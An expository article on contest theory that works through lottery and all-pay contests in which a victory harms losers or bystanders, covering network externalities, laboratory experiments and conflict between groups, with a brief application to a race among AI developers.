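# Contests whose winner imposes harm on losers and bystanders

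## Contests, prizes and the people a victory can hurt

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend something valuable to win a prize and get none of it back, win or lose. Parties pay for election campaigns, firms pay for research in the hope of a patent, and litigants pay lawyers. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* adds people looking for a good spot to catch a taxi and chefs who want a Michelin star, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, adds rivalry among siblings. Contest theory, the branch of game theory that studies these competitions, usually assumes that losers lose only what they spent. But a victory can also harm losers and bystanders. A competitor's new patent can take away a firm's customers, and a company that wins the right to build a plant may pollute a river that other people drink from. Economists use a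 smaller group of models to study how much rivals spend, and how careful they are, when the outcome hurts somebody.

### The parts of a contest

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by five parts: the contestants, the actions open to them, the prize, a rule that turns their actions into chances of winning, and the cost of acting. The actions are usually called effort, whether a contestant spends money, hours or soldiers. The prize, written V, is the value of winning to the winner, before subtracting the cost of effort. A losing contestant cannot recover effort already spent, such as money for campaign advertisements, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction keeps the money.

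The results of these models depend heavily on the rule that turns effort into chances of winning. The most common rule works like a raffle, in which each unit of effort counts as one ticket and a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the tickets. If three rivals put in 30, 20 and 10 units, their chances are one half, one third and one sixth. If nobody puts in any effort, all have the same chance. This is called the lottery contest, or the Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. The same fraction can also represent a share of a prize that rivals divide, such as a market, and Hirshleifer allows both readings.

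In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the highest effort always wins, and everyone still pays for their effort. A contestant who spends 30 against a rival's 29 takes the whole prize, and the rival loses 29. Tullock's general formula covers both rules by raising each effort to a power r before computing the shares. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, identify the lottery with r = 1 and the all-pay auction with an infinitely large r. A larger r makes a lead in effort more decisive. With efforts of 30 and 20, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time at r = 1, about 69% at r = 2 and about 98% at r = 10.

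Economists predict what rivals will spend by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. John Nash defined the concept in 1950. The contestants need not like the equilibrium or have agreed to it, and they may all prefer a different set of choices that none of them can bring about alone.

### What three equal rivals spend

Take a lottery contest among n contestants who all value the prize at V, and let each unit of effort cost one unit of money. Suppose one contestant spends x while the others together spend Y. Its expected gain is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

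x / (x + Y) × V − x

A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate Y / (x + Y)², and each extra unit costs 1. It pays to go on spending until the extra expected prize money just equals the extra cost:

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

Corchón proves that a contest of this kind has exactly one equilibrium and that in it all contestants spend the same amount. The others' total Y is therefore (n − 1)x, and everyone's total is nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1, and solving for x gives the basic result:

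x = (n − 1)V / n²

The contestants' total effort is (n − 1)V / n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so after subtracting its effort from V/n, it expects to gain V/n².

With three contestants and a prize worth 90, each spends 2 × 90 / 9 = 20. The total is 60, and each expects to gain 30 − 20 = 10. To check that this is an equilibrium, hold two rivals at 20 each and vary what the remaining contestant spends:

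| Own effort | Chance of winning | Expected prize | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 18 | 8 |
| 20 | 33.3% | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 42.9% | 38.6 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 50% | 45 | 5 |

No other amount does better than 20. After the draw, the winner is 70 ahead and each loser is 20 behind, so nobody has gained 10.

All three would do better if they spent nothing, since each would then have a one-in-three chance of winning 90 at no cost, an expected gain of 30. But when everyone else spends nothing, a contestant can be certain of winning by spending a single cent. Hirshleifer makes this point about two rivals, and it holds for any number.

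As the number of contestants rises, each puts in less effort, but their total effort increases. For a prize of 90, two contestants would each put in 22.5, or 45 together. Ten would each put in 8.1, or 81 together, and each could expect a net gain of 0.9. With more contestants, total effort approaches the value of the prize. Doubling the prize doubles everyone's effort if the number of contestants stays the same.

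Whether the effort spent on a contest is wasted depends on what it produces. Research that loses a patent race may still teach people something, whereas lobbying for a monopoly mostly decides who gets the privilege. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain the loss with Tullock's example of thieves, who use up time and resources in planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The theft itself only transfers money, but the planning leaves society poorer.

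The figure of 20 follows from the lottery rule and is not a forecast of what real rivals spend. Hirshleifer objected that under this rule peace can never be an equilibrium, although rivals do sometimes leave each other alone. He proposed a rule in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so a side that spends nothing keeps some chance. In his numerical example, two rivals contest a prize of 100, neither spends anything, and each expects 50. Tullock noticed that people seemed to spend far less on political privileges than their value would suggest. Hillman and Long report two of his explanations, that politicians in democracies must hand out favours by indirect and inefficient means and that groups often seek benefits that all their members share. The lottery contest remains the standard starting point partly because its equilibrium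 is easy to compute. It is also a convenient baseline, since any change in the 20 after a harm is added to the model must come from the harm.

### Stakes and externalities

The baseline assumes that a losing contestant gets zero, no matter who wins. The value of winning and the difference between winning and losing are therefore both 90, so in this case it doesn't matter which of the two drives effort.

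Chowdhury and Sheremeta model a contest between two players in which the winner receives W and the loser receives L, which can be positive, zero or negative. When both players lose what they spend and the spending has no side effects, each spends a quarter of W − L. With a prize of 90 and nothing for the loser, each spends 22.5, as before. A consolation prize of 30 reduces the gap to 60, so each spends 15, even though the first prize is still 90. Spending therefore depends on the gap, which this report calls the stake, meaning the difference to a contestant between winning and seeing a rival win.

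Contestants can have different stakes. Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants imply that in a two-player lottery contest, someone with a stake of 90 wins two times in three against someone with a stake of 45, because the first spends twice as much. A contestant can also have a different stake against each rival. A political party, for example, may care little about losing to a moderate but dread losing to an extremist.

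The harm people fear from a particular winner is an example of what economists call an externality, a gain or loss that one party's action or victory causes another and that no price reflects. The loss can be physical, such as damage from smoke, or financial, such as lost profits. An externality is identity-dependent when its size depends on who wins and who suffers. For example, a small shop may close if the chain across the street wins a good site, but may hardly be affected if a distant chain wins it.

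Even the harmless baseline has an externality, since every ticket one contestant buys makes the others' tickets worth less. This externality comes from effort, as do the spillovers that Chowdhury and Sheremeta study, such as research by one firm that gives its competitor useful information. The harms at issue here come from the victory, after the effort is over, and would occur even if the winner had spent nothing.

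### Who bears the harm

Victories differ in whom they hurt, and a contestant has a different reason to care in each case.

Sometimes a victory harms only the losers. Suppose several firms make the same product and one wins a patent on a cheaper way to make it. Customers may be happy with the change, but the winner takes business from the other firms, which end up worse off than if nobody had made the invention. A firm that earned 50 a year before the patent and 35 afterwards has lost 15 a year, on top of whatever it spent on its own research. This yearly loss is an example of loser harm, written h, which is what a contestant loses when a rival wins.

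Bystander harm, written B, falls on people outside the contest. For example, two companies compete for a licence to build a polluting plant beside a river. The people downstream get dirty water whichever company wins. The owners of both companies live elsewhere, so the losing company misses out only on the licence.

The remaining case is an accident that harms everyone, including the winner. For example, several firms might race to be first with a new kind of reactor. The winner neglects safety, the reactor fails, and the fallout ruins the surrounding region and every firm in the industry. The shared loss, written L, is what each contestant loses in such an accident, whoever caused it. Harm to the public still counts as bystander harm. Unlike the loss of a market, the harm from an accident occurs only if something goes wrong, and the likelihood of that depends partly on how careful the winner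 was.

Whether someone is a loser or a bystander depends on whether they take part in the contest. If the people downstream hire lobbyists to stop the plant, they have entered the contest, and the dirty water becomes part of their loss when a rival wins. Hillman and Long mention models of this sort, in which consumers spend money to resist a firm seeking a monopoly. Real cases also mix the categories, as when fumes from the plant reach the losing company's offices.

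### Where the models came from

Research on these contests grew out of work on wasted effort. Tullock argued in 1967 that the cost of a monopoly includes what people spend fighting over it, and in 1980 he supplied the raffle-like contest model that most later work uses. His contestants care only whether they win. *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster 1993) gave each contestant a list of values, one for each possible winner, so that a losing contestant can care who wins. Tullock's model is a special case. Auction theory reached a similar idea soon afterwards. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti 1996), a seller faces buyers who suffer when somebody else gets the object, a situation suggested by the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union.

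A catastrophic accident with an advanced AI system also raises the question of whom a victory can hurt. Developers competing to build the most capable system spend money on computing and staff that they cannot recover if a rival gets there first. If the winner then deploys a system it cannot control, the accident might harm only the public. It might also harm the winner and rival developers, who could suffer from the catastrophe itself or from a ban on the whole industry. Models of an AI race therefore let each developer choose how much precaution to take as well as how much effort to make. Precaution lowers the chance of an accident but usually slows the developer or takes more effort.

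Contest models fit AI development imperfectly, because developers may well end up dividing the market, with no single winner. The lottery formula can describe market shares as easily as chances of winning, but a model of accidents must then specify whether one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster or whether the danger grows with each developer's share. Still, as in a contest, a developer that fears an accident can slow down and take more care, which may give the lead to a less careful rival. Would the prospect of a disaster make such rivals spend less and build more carefully, or would each hurry to keep the dangerous technology out of the others' hands?

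## Harm to the losers raises the stake and the effort

In the basic lottery contest, three rivals for a prize of 90 spend 20 each, and none of them cares which of the other two wins. If a rival's victory also harms the losers, each contestant has a second reason to spend, to keep the others from winning. The extra spending can be large and can leave every contestant worse off than if the prize had never existed.

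### A value for every possible winner

Linster gave each contestant a list of values. Here v_ij denotes the value to contestant i of a victory by j, so v_ii is the value to i of its own victory. A firm in a three-way race might have the list 90, 0 and −30. It gains 90 if it wins, is unaffected if a distant firm wins, and loses 30 if its closest competitor wins. The contestants are risk neutral, meaning they judge a gamble by its average result, so a sure loss of 30 is as bad as an even chance of losing 60.

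To see how much such a contestant spends, let x_j be the effort of contestant j and X the effort of all of them together. In a lottery contest j wins with probability x_j / X, so contestant i expects

(sum over every possible winner j of v_ij × x_j / X) − x_i

If i buys one more ticket, its own chance of winning rises by (X − x_i) / X². That gain comes out of the rivals' chances, and each rival j gives up x_j / X² of it. Whatever chance i takes from j turns a victory by j into a victory by i, which is worth v_ii − v_ij to i. The extra ticket costs 1, so i goes on buying until the gain has fallen to 1. Multiplying through by X² gives a condition that every contestant who spends anything must meet in equilibrium:

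X² = sum over rivals j of x_j (v_ii − v_ij)

For a contestant who stays out, the right-hand side must be no larger than X².

The difference v_ii − v_ij is i's stake against j. The condition adds up these stakes, each weighted by the rival's spending, because rivals who spend more are more likely to win. Three contestants who each spend 20 for a prize of 90 meet the condition, because 20 × 90 + 20 × 90 = 3,600, which is the square of their total spending of 60. If all of i's entries fell by 50, including the one for its own victory, its stakes and effort would stay the same.

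In Tullock's contest every v_ij is zero except a contestant's value for its own victory, so every stake equals V. Linster showed that his model also includes one that Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg published in 1990, in which the prize is a public good that everyone on the winning side enjoys, whether or not they contributed. Suppose two towns lobby for a hospital worth 90 to each resident. A resident gains as much from a neighbour's successful lobbying as from her own, so her stake against her neighbours is zero and her stake against anyone in the other town is 90. For both towns the condition becomes X² = 90 × the other town's effort, so each town spends 22.5, the same as each of two lone contestants would. A town of a thousand people lobbies no harder than a single person would, because each resident is willing to leave the lobbying to her neighbours.

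Boosey and Brown (2021), in *Contests with Network Externalities*, distinguish prizes that are private goods from prizes that are pure public goods. Rivals for a private good have a stake equal to the prize, while people who share a public good have no stake in which of them wins. When losers suffer harm, the stake is larger than the prize.

### The same harm to every loser

Take the simplest harm, in which every loser loses h whoever wins. Each contestant's list holds V for its own victory and −h for any other, so its stake against every rival is V + h. All n contestants are in the same position. If each spends x, the condition becomes n²x² = (n − 1)x(V + h), and therefore

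x = (n − 1)(V + h) / n²

This is the formula for a contest without harm, with V + h in place of V. Boosey and Brown prove in *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests* that a contest of this kind has no other equilibrium if the harm is smaller than the prize.

With three contestants, a prize of 90 and a harm of 30, each contestant spends 2 × 120 / 9 = 26.7 instead of the 20 it would spend without the harm. Each wins 90 one time in three and loses 30 the other two times, which averages 10. After subtracting its effort, it expects −16.7, compared with +10 without the harm. The harm itself accounts for 20 of that 26.7 drop, and the extra effort for the other 6.7.

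Contestants stay in despite a negative expected payoff because quitting would be worse. A contestant who spent nothing would save 26.7, but one of the other two would then win for certain, and the quitter would lose 30. Staying in is better by 13.3. In the harmless contest a quitter loses nothing, and the advantage of staying in is only 10. Harm therefore makes the contest worse for everyone while strengthening the incentive to stay in.

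| Harm to each loser | Effort each | Total effort | Expected payoff | Payoff from quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 26.7 | 80 | −16.7 | −30 |
| 45 | 30 | 90 | −30 | −45 |
| 60 | 33.3 | 100 | −43.3 | −60 |
| 90 | 40 | 120 | −70 | −90 |

A contestant's expected payoff is (V + h) / n² − h, which is negative when h exceeds V / (n² − 1). For three contestants and a prize of 90, the threshold is 11.25, an eighth of the prize. Above it, all three would be better off without the contest, but none can gain by withdrawing alone.

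Harm can also push total effort above the prize, which never happens without harm. Total effort is (n − 1)(V + h) / n, which exceeds V when h is greater than V / (n − 1). With a prize of 90, this requires a harm above 90 for two contestants, above 45 for three, and above 10 for ten.

With a harm of 60, each of the three contestants has 150 at stake, because winning brings the prize of 90 and avoids the loss of 60. Each spends 33.3, which is reasonable from its own point of view. Together they spend 100 on a prize of 90, which would be a mistake in a harmless contest. The two losers also suffer a harm of 60 each, so the group ends up 130 worse off.

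### When only some rivals are dangerous

Harm rarely falls on all losers equally. Suppose the prize is still 90, and A and B are close competitors who each lose 30 if the other wins. A third contestant, C, harms nobody by winning and doesn't care which of the others wins. A's stake is 120 against B and 90 against C, while C's stake is 90 against either of them.

By symmetry A and B spend the same amount, a, and C spends c. The conditions are:

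- for A and for B: X² = 120a + 90c
- for C: X² = 90a + 90a = 180a

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives 90c = 60a, so C spends two thirds as much as A. Total effort is then 8a/3, and substituting this into C's condition gives a = 25.3 and c = 16.9.

A and B each spend more than the baseline of 20. C spends less, although its stake has not changed, because the extra tickets that A and B buy lower its chance of winning and make each further ticket worth less to it. The hostility between A and B, in which C has no part, reduces C's expected payoff by nearly half, from 10 to 5.6. A and B each expect −2.8.

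As the harm h between A and B grows, C spends even less. C spends (V − h) / V times what A spends, so it drops out when h reaches V. At that point A and B spend 45 each. If C added one unit to that pool of 90, it would have a 1-in-90 chance of winning 90, so it would expect to win back only the unit it spent. Likewise, if three contestants fear one another and a fourth is neutral, the fourth drops out once the other three together spend 90, which happens at a harm of 45 in the table above. The more contestants there are in a feud, the less harm it takes to drive out the neutral ones.

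Harm can also run in one direction. Suppose A loses 30 if B wins, but B loses nothing if A wins, and C is neutral as before. Solving the three conditions gives an effort of 25.2 for A and 18.9 each for B and C. The harm from a win by B enters A's payoff but not B's, so it gives B no reason to hold back. B spends slightly less than it would in a harmless contest only because A spends more.

### Friends and rivals on a network

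With many contestants, a full set of lists becomes hard to read. Boosey and Brown draw the contestants as points and link two of them if a victory by either affects the other. A negative link means each harms the other by winning, and a positive link means each benefits the other by winning. Position in the network matters, as in the baseball example from their 2021 paper. The Boston Red Sox would rather see a star player sign with the San Diego Padres than with the New York Yankees, because the Yankees play in Boston's own division. The model requires each link to work equally in both directions, which rules out one-sided fear like A's, and requires every effect to be smaller than the prize.

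Suppose six contestants stand in a ring, and each harms only its two neighbours by winning. With a prize of 90 and a harm of 30, each has a stake of 120 against its neighbours and 90 against the other three rivals, so the condition gives an effort of (2 × 120 + 3 × 90) / 36 = 14.2. Each contestant's effort would be 12.5 if winning harmed no one and 16.7 if it harmed all five losers. Effort rises steadily with the number of rivals each winner harms, as it does with the size of the harm.

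If the links carry benefits instead of harm, effort falls. Suppose six towns around a lake each lobby for a hospital that their two neighbours could also use. If a town values its own hospital at 90 and a neighbour's at 45, there is an equilibrium in which every town spends 10. But there are now two others, in which every second town spends 20 and the towns in between spend nothing. An idle town has a two-in-three chance that one of its neighbours will win, so it would gain nothing by lobbying. The three active towns aren't neighbours, so they compete like the three rivals in the harmless contest.

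Boosey and Brown prove that at least one equilibrium always exists and give conditions that guarantee there is only one. The conditions depend on α, the strength of the strongest link as a share of the prize, and on the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, scaled so that the strongest link is 1 or −1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network reinforces a pattern in which some contestants spend more while those linked to them spend less. When all the links are negative, there is only one equilibrium if α is below 1 divided by the eigenvalue's absolute value. If any link is positive, the guarantee also requires α to be at most one half and at most half of (n − 2) / Δ, where Δ is the largest total of link weights that any contestant has.

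For the ring of friendly towns the lowest eigenvalue is −2, so the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium as long as the benefit is below half the prize. Extra equilibria appear at exactly one half, so no higher threshold would work in this case. The test is less useful for a ring of rivals. The lowest eigenvalue is again −2, and the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only while the harm is below half the prize, although Boosey and Brown state that there is only one for any harm smaller than the prize. Their statement holds at 80% of the prize, the level they later used in a laboratory. Checking the conditions for each possible set of active contestants on the ring turns up only the equilibrium in which all six spend the same.

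When contestants have both friends and rivals, the same contest can have very different equilibria. In one of Boosey and Brown's examples, each of six contestants has one bitter rival, two fairly good friends and two milder ones. The prize is 90. A contestant suffers harm of 72 if the rival wins, and gains 24 if a good friend wins or 12 if a milder friend wins, so the benefits from the four friends exactly balance the harm from the rival. In one equilibrium everybody spends 12.5, as they would if there were no links, and expects a payoff of 2.5. In another, a single pair of rivals spend 40.5 each and expect −31.5 each. The other four spend nothing and each expect 18, because they are friends of both.

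The contestants' preferences don't determine which of these outcomes will occur. Any of the three pairs could end up in the duel, and neither duellist would then quit alone, because quitting would mean a certain loss of 72. This limits how well effort can be predicted from a list of harms, but the limitation arises from the mixture of friendship and enmity. When harm is the only kind of link, nobody can make no effort and hope that a friend wins.

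Position also affects who is likely to win. In a star, one contestant at the centre is linked to all five others, who have no links among themselves. If the links are negative, the centre is harmed if any of the other five wins, while each outer contestant is harmed only if the centre wins. When the harm is 80% of the prize, the centre spends nearly three times as much as each outer contestant and wins 36% of the time, against 13% for each of the others. The most likely winner is therefore the contestant whose victory harms five others rather than one.

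### What players did in a laboratory

Boosey and Brown, in *Contests with network-based externalities* (2022), tested these predictions on 330 students at Florida State University, in 55 fixed groups of six. In every round each student received 800 tokens and chose how many to spend on a lottery contest for a prize of 500. Each group had one of four networks: everybody linked to everybody, a ring, a star, or two linked centres with two outer players each.

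The first ten rounds involved no harm. Players then went through three blocks, in an order that varied by session: 15 rounds in which a victory cost every player linked to the winner 400 tokens, 15 in which it earned each of them 400, and ten more with no effect on others. Players saw the network, their own place in it and, after each round, what everybody had spent. At the end they were paid for one randomly chosen round from each block, at 400 tokens to the dollar.

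Without harm, the formula gives an effort of 69.4 tokens for every player in every network. The table compares the averages from the later harmless rounds with those from the rounds with harm.

| Position | Observed, no harm | Predicted, harm | Observed, harm | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All linked | 123.4 | 125.0 | 180.3 | +55.6 | +56.9 |
| Ring | 114.7 | 91.7 | 168.9 | +22.2 | +54.2 |
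| Star, centre | 161.4 | 206.6 | 256.1 | +137.2 | +94.6 |
| Star, outer | 143.2 | 74.4 | 179.2 | +5.0 | +36.0 |
| Two centres, centre | 125.3 | 157.9 | 213.0 | +88.5 | +87.7 |
| Two centres, outer | 137.4 | 60.7 | 168.4 | −8.7 | +31.0 |

Harm raised spending in every position. When all six players were linked, the rise almost exactly matched the prediction, which is the experiment's best support for the idea that harm works like a bigger prize. Players were less sensitive than predicted to how many rivals could hurt them. In the ring, where only two could, they spent about as much as when all five could, although the formula predicts a 33-token difference. Outer players, whom only the centre could harm, were predicted to barely change their spending or even cut it, but they raised it by more than 30 tokens. In the star, this rise was no longer statistically significant in the last six rounds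 of each block.

The predictions were much further off for the level of spending than for the changes in it. In the first ten rounds, before harms or benefits were introduced, average spending was between 180 and 198 tokens in the four networks, more than two and a half times the predicted 69.4. Six players spending 190 each spent about 1,140 tokens in total on a prize of 500. A player facing five rivals who spent that much would have done best to spend nothing, for the same reason that C drops out when A and B spend too much. Spending fell with practice but stayed well above the prediction, as it usually does in laboratory contests. So harm alone can't explain the overspending in the rounds with harm.

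Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. To measure this, Boosey and Brown ended each session with a contest for a prize of zero tokens. About 22% of the students paid something to win it, and the few who paid more than 100 tokens had averaged 346 in the first ten rounds. But the 78% who paid nothing had still averaged 175. A taste for winning, at least as this test measures it, explains why some students spent much more than others but leaves most of the overspending unexplained. Researchers have also proposed mistakes, a concern for doing better than others and misjudged probabilities as explanations.

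The ring with positive links was the only setting in the experiment with several equilibria, and in two of them every second player sits out. The three biggest spenders were clearly ahead of the rest and sat in alternate places in only 18 of 165 rounds. Picking three of the six players at random would produce alternate places in about 16. Some groups settled into a pattern of a few big spenders and several idle players, but there is little sign that they were coordinating on the network.

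In the star with harm, centre players spent an average of 206 tokens over the last six rounds, almost exactly the predicted 207. But the outer players spent 158 each, about twice their predicted amount, and the centre's best reply to that would have been roughly 53. So the centre players were also overspending, even though they matched the prediction. In a few groups the centre gave up and spent nothing.

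Boosey and Brown suggest that the outer players spent so much because they cared about the group's total payoff. A win for the centre cost the other five players a total of 2,000 tokens, while a win for an outer player cost the centre 400. Going by the averages for the last six rounds, the centre held about a fifth of the tickets instead of the 36% that theory predicts, so the overspending did make the most harmful outcome less likely. The outer players may also have spent more than the formula predicts because they feared their own losses. The experiment was not designed to tell these motives apart, and the sums were small, with a prize worth $1.25 and a harm of $1.

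## Hostile groups and contests won by the highest effort

In an all-pay auction, unlike a lottery contest, a contestant who spends less than a rival has no chance of winning. Harm to the losers is more damaging under this rule, and it can cause moderate contestants to drop out.

### Two contestants who fear each other

Suppose two contestants, A and B, compete for a prize of 90, and the loser suffers a harm of 30, so each has 120 at stake. No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. If A always spent 50, B would spend 51, and A would then prefer 52. Once their efforts neared 120, one of them would do better to spend nothing, and the other would then cut its effort to just above zero. In equilibrium, each contestant therefore draws its effort at random from a probability distribution.

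A contestant will choose at random among several amounts only if they all pay the same on average, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) solves a wider class of these contests with the same principle. Suppose B draws its effort evenly from the range 0 to 120. If A spends x, it wins with probability x/120, so it expects

(x/120) × 90 − (1 − x/120) × 30 − x = −30

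The x cancels out, so A's expected payoff is −30 whether it spends 10, 60 or 110. It has no reason to spend more than 120, because 120 already wins for certain. Choosing effort uniformly at random from 0 to 120 is therefore a best reply for A, and by symmetry for B. For any prize V and harm h, each contestant chooses effort uniformly at random from 0 to V + h, total effort averages V + h, and each contestant's expected payoff is −h.

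| Rule | Harm to the loser | Average effort each | Average total | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Lottery | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 0 | 45 | 90 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 30 | 60 | 120 | −30 |

With a harm of 30, the two contestants together spend an average of 120 on a prize of 90, though the total in a single contest can be anything from 0 to 240. Each does no better on average than if it had made no effort and let the other win. Any harm makes average total effort exceed the prize in an all-pay auction, but in a two-player lottery the harm must be larger than the prize.

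Harm has this effect only if both sides fear it. Suppose A loses 30 if B wins, but B loses nothing if A wins. B will never spend more than its stake of 90, so A never needs to spend more than 90 to win. In equilibrium A chooses its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 90 equally likely. B spends nothing a quarter of the time and otherwise chooses in the same way. Total effort averages 78.75, less than the 90 they would spend without harm, because A's larger stake discourages B from competing. In a lottery the same one-sided harm raises total effort from 45 to 51.4.

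### When a third contestant stays out

If every loser suffers the same harm whoever wins, adding contestants changes little. Three contestants with a prize of 90 and a harm of 30 still spend a total of 120 on average and expect −30 each, whereas in a lottery they would spend 80 and expect −16.7 each. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1995) that a contest among three or more identical contestants has infinitely many equilibria, but all of them have the same average total effort and the same expected payoffs.

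The outcome changes when only some rivals are dangerous. In the earlier feud, A and B each lose 30 if the other wins, and C is neutral. C took part in the lottery but spends nothing in an all-pay auction. A and B each choose their spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 120 equally likely, and C has to beat both of them. If C spends 60, it has an even chance against each and so a one-in-four chance of winning, which gives it an expected prize of only 22.5. If it spends 120, it is sure to win 90 but loses 30 overall. C would lose money on average at any other positive amount too.

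Klose and Kovenock (2012), in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, prove that this is the only equilibrium. C drops out however small the harm between A and B, while in a lottery C drops out only when the harm is as large as the prize. Their proof shows that if the two active contestants have the same stake against each other, a third stays out as long as the average of its own stakes against them is no higher than that shared stake.

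In an all-pay auction where winning harms no one, if three contestants value the prize at 100, 80 and 40, only the first two are active. Klose and Kovenock (2015), in *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium with just two active contestants. The condition implies that such an equilibrium still exists when the externalities are small. Larger externalities can make a third contestant active and can produce several equilibria with different payoffs.

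### Identical contestants with different fates

One of Klose and Kovenock's examples has three contestants, A, B and C, with B hostile to the other two. The prize is worth 1, and A and C benefit from each other's victories. Subtracting that benefit from every payoff leaves the stakes unchanged and turns the example into one about harm. With a prize of 90 and a harm of 30, A and C each lose 30 if B wins, and B loses 30 if either of them wins. A and C do not harm each other. The stake is therefore 120 between B and either of the others, and 90 between A and C.

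In one equilibrium, A exerts no effort, and B and C compete as if A were absent, each choosing an effort uniformly at random between 0 and 120. B and C each have an expected payoff of −30. A loses 30 if B wins and nothing if C wins, so its expected payoff is −15. A would not gain by competing, because its average stake against B and C is 105, which is below 120.

A and C are identical, but C's expected payoff is 15 lower. C's effort gives A a one-in-two chance of escaping the harm. C can't gain by quitting too, because B would then win for certain and C would lose 30, which is already its expected loss. There is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which C rests and A fights.

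In another equilibrium all three take part, and A and C behave alike. A and C each spend nothing about 30% of the time, B always spends something, and nobody spends more than about 109. B can win with a single cent if A and C both spend nothing, which happens 9% of the time. Spending that cent gives B an expected payoff of −18.9. Every amount in B's range must give the same expected payoff, so B's overall expected payoff is also −18.9, as are A's and C's.

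| | Total effort | B wins | A expects | B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, A stays out | 120 | 50% | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| All-pay auction, all take part | 103.5 | 44% | −18.9 | −18.9 | −18.9 |
| Lottery | 73.8 | 38% | −6.6 | −12.2 | −6.6 |

In a harmless all-pay auction, a loser gets the same payoff whoever wins, so the payoff a contestant can secure does not depend on which of its rivals are fighting each other. Here A suffers no harm if C wins but a harm of 30 if B wins, so A's payoff depends on whether C is resisting B. The harms alone therefore don't determine what each contestant will lose, or even which of two identical contestants will fight.

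By Klose and Kovenock's formulas, the three have a higher combined payoff in the lottery than in the all-pay equilibrium where all take part, at every strength of externality. This contradicts their statement that the all-pay equilibrium gives the higher combined payoff when the externalities are large enough.

Laboratory players only partly follow these predictions. Klose's doctoral dissertation, *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities*, reports on auctions among three players in identical positions. When a victory harmed the others, even experienced players spent significantly more on average than in equilibrium. Their bids also tended to cluster around two levels instead of spreading evenly over the range. Klose could explain the pattern by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

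Kovenock, Song and Trevisan's *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (2026) found the usual overspending in lottery contests when players did not care which rival won. When losers' payoffs depended on who won, total spending was not statistically different from the equilibrium. Boosey and Brown's players, by contrast, overspent heavily in every network with harm. Failing to detect a difference does not show that theory and behaviour agree, so the experiments leave open how much people spend when they fear particular winners.

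### Conflict between groups

Parties, religions and regions fight as groups, and their size matters as well as their hostility. In *Conflict and Distribution*, Esteban and Ray (1999) divide a population into groups that each want a different outcome, such as a different official language, and that compete in a lottery contest. They call the total spent the level of conflict, and they define the distance between two groups as the stake that a member of one has against the other.

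Two assumptions give large groups an advantage. Each group acts as one, so nobody leaves the effort to fellow members, unlike the townspeople lobbying for a hospital. Each person's cost also rises more and more steeply with effort. If an effort of r costs r²/2, ten people contributing 1 each bear a total cost of 5, while one person contributing 10 bears a cost of 50.

With this cost, a member of group i contributes an amount r_i that satisfies

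r_i² = s_i × (sum over rival groups j of s_j × v_ij)

where s_i is the group's share of all spending and v_ij is its distance from group j. Esteban and Ray prove that when any distance grows and none shrinks, total conflict rises. This is the group version of the finding that harm raises effort.

Conflict also depends on the sizes of the groups. When two groups are at a distance of 1 from each other, everyone contributes the same amount, and the level of conflict is the square root of the product of the two population shares. Conflict is 0.5 when each group has 50% of the population and 0.3 when the split is 90% to 10%. If hostility is mutual, no division of the population creates more conflict than two equal groups at the greatest distance.

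A small move towards two equal groups can reduce conflict, even though completing the move raises it to that maximum. Three equal groups, all at a distance of 1 from one another, produce a conflict of 0.471. If people move from one group equally into the other two, conflict falls by about 1%, to 0.467, when the groups are 42%, 42% and 16%, then rises to 0.5 as the smallest group vanishes.

The result about two equal groups also fails when hostility is one-sided. In one of Esteban and Ray's examples, each of three groups strongly dislikes a second group (a distance of 16) but only mildly dislikes the third (a distance of 1), which strongly dislikes it. Any two of these groups produce a conflict of at most 1, because one side of every pair cares little. All three together produce 1.37, because each group now faces a group it strongly dislikes.

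### Radicals and centrists

Now place three groups on a line, with a radical group at each end and a centrist group between them. A radical loses a if the centre wins and b, which is larger, if the other radicals win. A centrist loses a if either radical group wins. Esteban and Ray call the situation extremist when radicals contribute more than their share of the population and moderate when they contribute less. If each radical group makes up a proportion n of the population, the situation is extremist when

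n > a / (b + 2a)

When b is twice a, the threshold is a quarter of the population. With a cost of r²/2, two radical groups that each have 30% of the population together contribute 64% of the resources, slightly more than their 60% share of the population. If they have 20% each, they contribute 37%, slightly less than their 40% share. Radicals have more to lose, but a very small group has little influence on the odds, which discourages its members from contributing.

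Klose and Kovenock reach a starker result with the all-pay auction. Suppose two radicals and a centrist compete, and each values its own victory at 100. Each radical values a win by the centrist at 50 and a win by the other radical at 25. The centrist values a win by either radical at 50. The radicals therefore have a stake of 75 against each other, and the centrist has a stake of 50 against each of them.

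In a lottery contest, each radical spends 16, the centrist spends 8, and the centrist wins one time in five. In an all-pay auction, each radical chooses its spending uniformly at random between 0 and 75, so the two spend 75 together on average, while the centrist spends nothing and never wins. Yet a win by the centrist has the highest total value to the three contestants, 200 compared with 175 for a win by either radical.

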